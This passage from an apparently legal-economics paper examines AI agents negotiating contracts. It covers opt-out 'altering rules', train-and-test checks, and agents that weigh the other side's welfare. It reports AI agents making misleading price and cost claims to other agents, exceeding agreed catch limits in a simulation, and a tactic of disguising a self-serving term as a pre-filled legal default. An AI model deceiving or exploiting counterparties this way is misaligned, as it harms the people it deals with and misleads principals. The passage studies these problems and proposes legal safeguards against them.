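There is some evidence that AI agents make misleading claims and fail to question them. *Used Car Salesbots?* includes a negotiation over a kilogram of rice between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6. The seller would have accepted $1.29 but told the less informed buyer that $1.95, 51 percent more, was a "fair price."

In a conversation reported in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a GPT-5.1 buyer accepted a false claim about a Claude Sonnet 5 seller's cost and reasoned from it. The seller's real cost was 22.4, below every offer the buyer made. The seller then rejected a price of 26, which would have given it a gain of 3.6 and the buyer 0.6, and the deal failed. This is a single conversation about prices and costs, so it shows that such mistakes happen but not how often. A false claim about a statute should be easier to expose, because the buyer's agent can read the statute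 but can't inspect the seller's accounts.

Presentation may matter as much as the false claim. Language models followed a default more often when the prompt described it as pre-filled than when the prompt invited them to choose any value. A supplier's agent could exploit this by sending a form with its own choice of remedy already entered under the heading "standard legal terms." A digital fingerprint would prove that both agents had the same form, but not that the form matched the law.

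### Rules on how to opt out

Ayres calls the conditions for replacing a default "altering rules." Lawmakers must decide both what the default should contain and what parties have to say or do to opt out. Some altering rules make opting out easy. For example, under the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can exclude implied warranties with a few words such as "as is." Others are meant to reduce mistakes, even if they make opting out harder.

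An altering rule that requires clarity could deter false defaults. The Code has a mild version of this rule. A clause that excludes the implied warranty of merchantability must generally mention merchantability, although phrases such as "as is" also work. A stricter rule might require any clause on remedies to name the default it replaces. An agent that had presented its own term as the default would then have to expose the lie to comply. If it did not comply, a court would disregard the clause and award lost profits.

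Strict wording requirements can also hurt honest parties. In *Stanford v. Roche* (2009), a researcher had signed an agreement in which he "agree[d] to assign" inventions to Stanford University. The court held that these words did not transfer future inventions automatically, whereas "do hereby assign" would have. Language models can easily reproduce such wording, but they must first identify which wording is required.

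Courts often make it difficult to know what wording will opt out of a default. In *United States v. Wegematic* (1966), Judge Henry Friendly held a computer manufacturer responsible for the risk that its new technology would fail, and wrote that the language for avoiding this risk "is well known and often used." He didn't quote any, and Ayres could not find a scholar who had identified it. *Regulating Opt-Out* recommends that judges who reject an attempt to opt out normally state what wording would have worked. Two agents could then copy the same sentence and know its effect. However, later courts may treat the suggested wording as the only acceptable wording, which would hurt parties who had never read the case.

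Ayres also proposes "train-and-test" altering rules, which require a party to learn what a term means and show that it understands. Agents could do this at little cost. Before signing, each might answer a standard question, such as what the buyer receives if the supplier fails to deliver, and the contract would take effect only if their answers matched. In the example of deliberate silence, the supplier's agent would answer "out-of-pocket loss," and the buyer's agent would have to correct the mistake or give a false answer that a court could later examine. The mistake costs the pair 2, so a test that costs 0.02 is worthwhile if it prevents such a mistake in more than 1 percent of contracts.

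### Agents that weigh the other side's welfare

Developers could also try to build agents that don't want to exploit each other. Huang and colleagues represent such an agent as one that maximizes

*V* = *u* + λ*W*,

where *u* is its own payoff, *W* is the total payoff of all the parties, and λ is the weight it gives to that total. They estimated λ for five models from their choices in simple games. It was at or near zero for four of them, so most of the models behaved as if they cared only about their own payoffs. The exception was GPT-4o, with an estimate of at least 4.1.

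Enforcement did not remove the motive to exploit others. In the researchers' fishing simulation, agents told to maximize their own payoff tried to exceed the agreed catch limit in 28.2 percent of rounds even when a program enforced it. With an unenforced agreement in ordinary language, the figure was 38.7 percent.

In the remedy game, concern for the total makes an agent more willing to accept the other side's remedy. With weight λ, the supplier's agent should give way if the chance that the buyer's agent will insist on lost profits exceeds

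(6 + 10λ)/(10 + 20λ).

This threshold is 60 percent when λ is 0 and about 53 percent when λ is 1, and it approaches 50 percent as λ grows. Two agents with a very large λ would hardly care which remedy they matched on, but they would still need to choose the same one. A default could help them do that, and neither would have much reason to resist it.

Against a selfish opponent, however, the same concern can be expensive. In the earlier example, where the supplier pays to replace a binding lost-profits default with the narrower remedy, the default is worth 4 + 10λ to the supplier's agent, and the narrower remedy is worth 8 − *t* + 12λ after a payment of *t*. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to 4 + 2λ. With λ equal to 1, it would pay as much as 6, leaving its principal with 2 instead of the 4 that the default guaranteed.

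Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause cooperation to collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code to verify that a partner is cooperative before dealing with it. But an agent that reveals how much it values the other side's welfare also reveals how much it would concede.

A principal can limit such losses with a fixed check that rejects any deal worse than its fallback. In another conversation from *Who Should Know What?*, two GPT-5.1 agents knew each other's values. The buyer nevertheless agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it, and a safeguard blocked the trade. This saved the buyer 13.6, but both agents ended with nothing. Any price between the seller's cost of 35 and the buyer's value of 41.4 would have benefited both.
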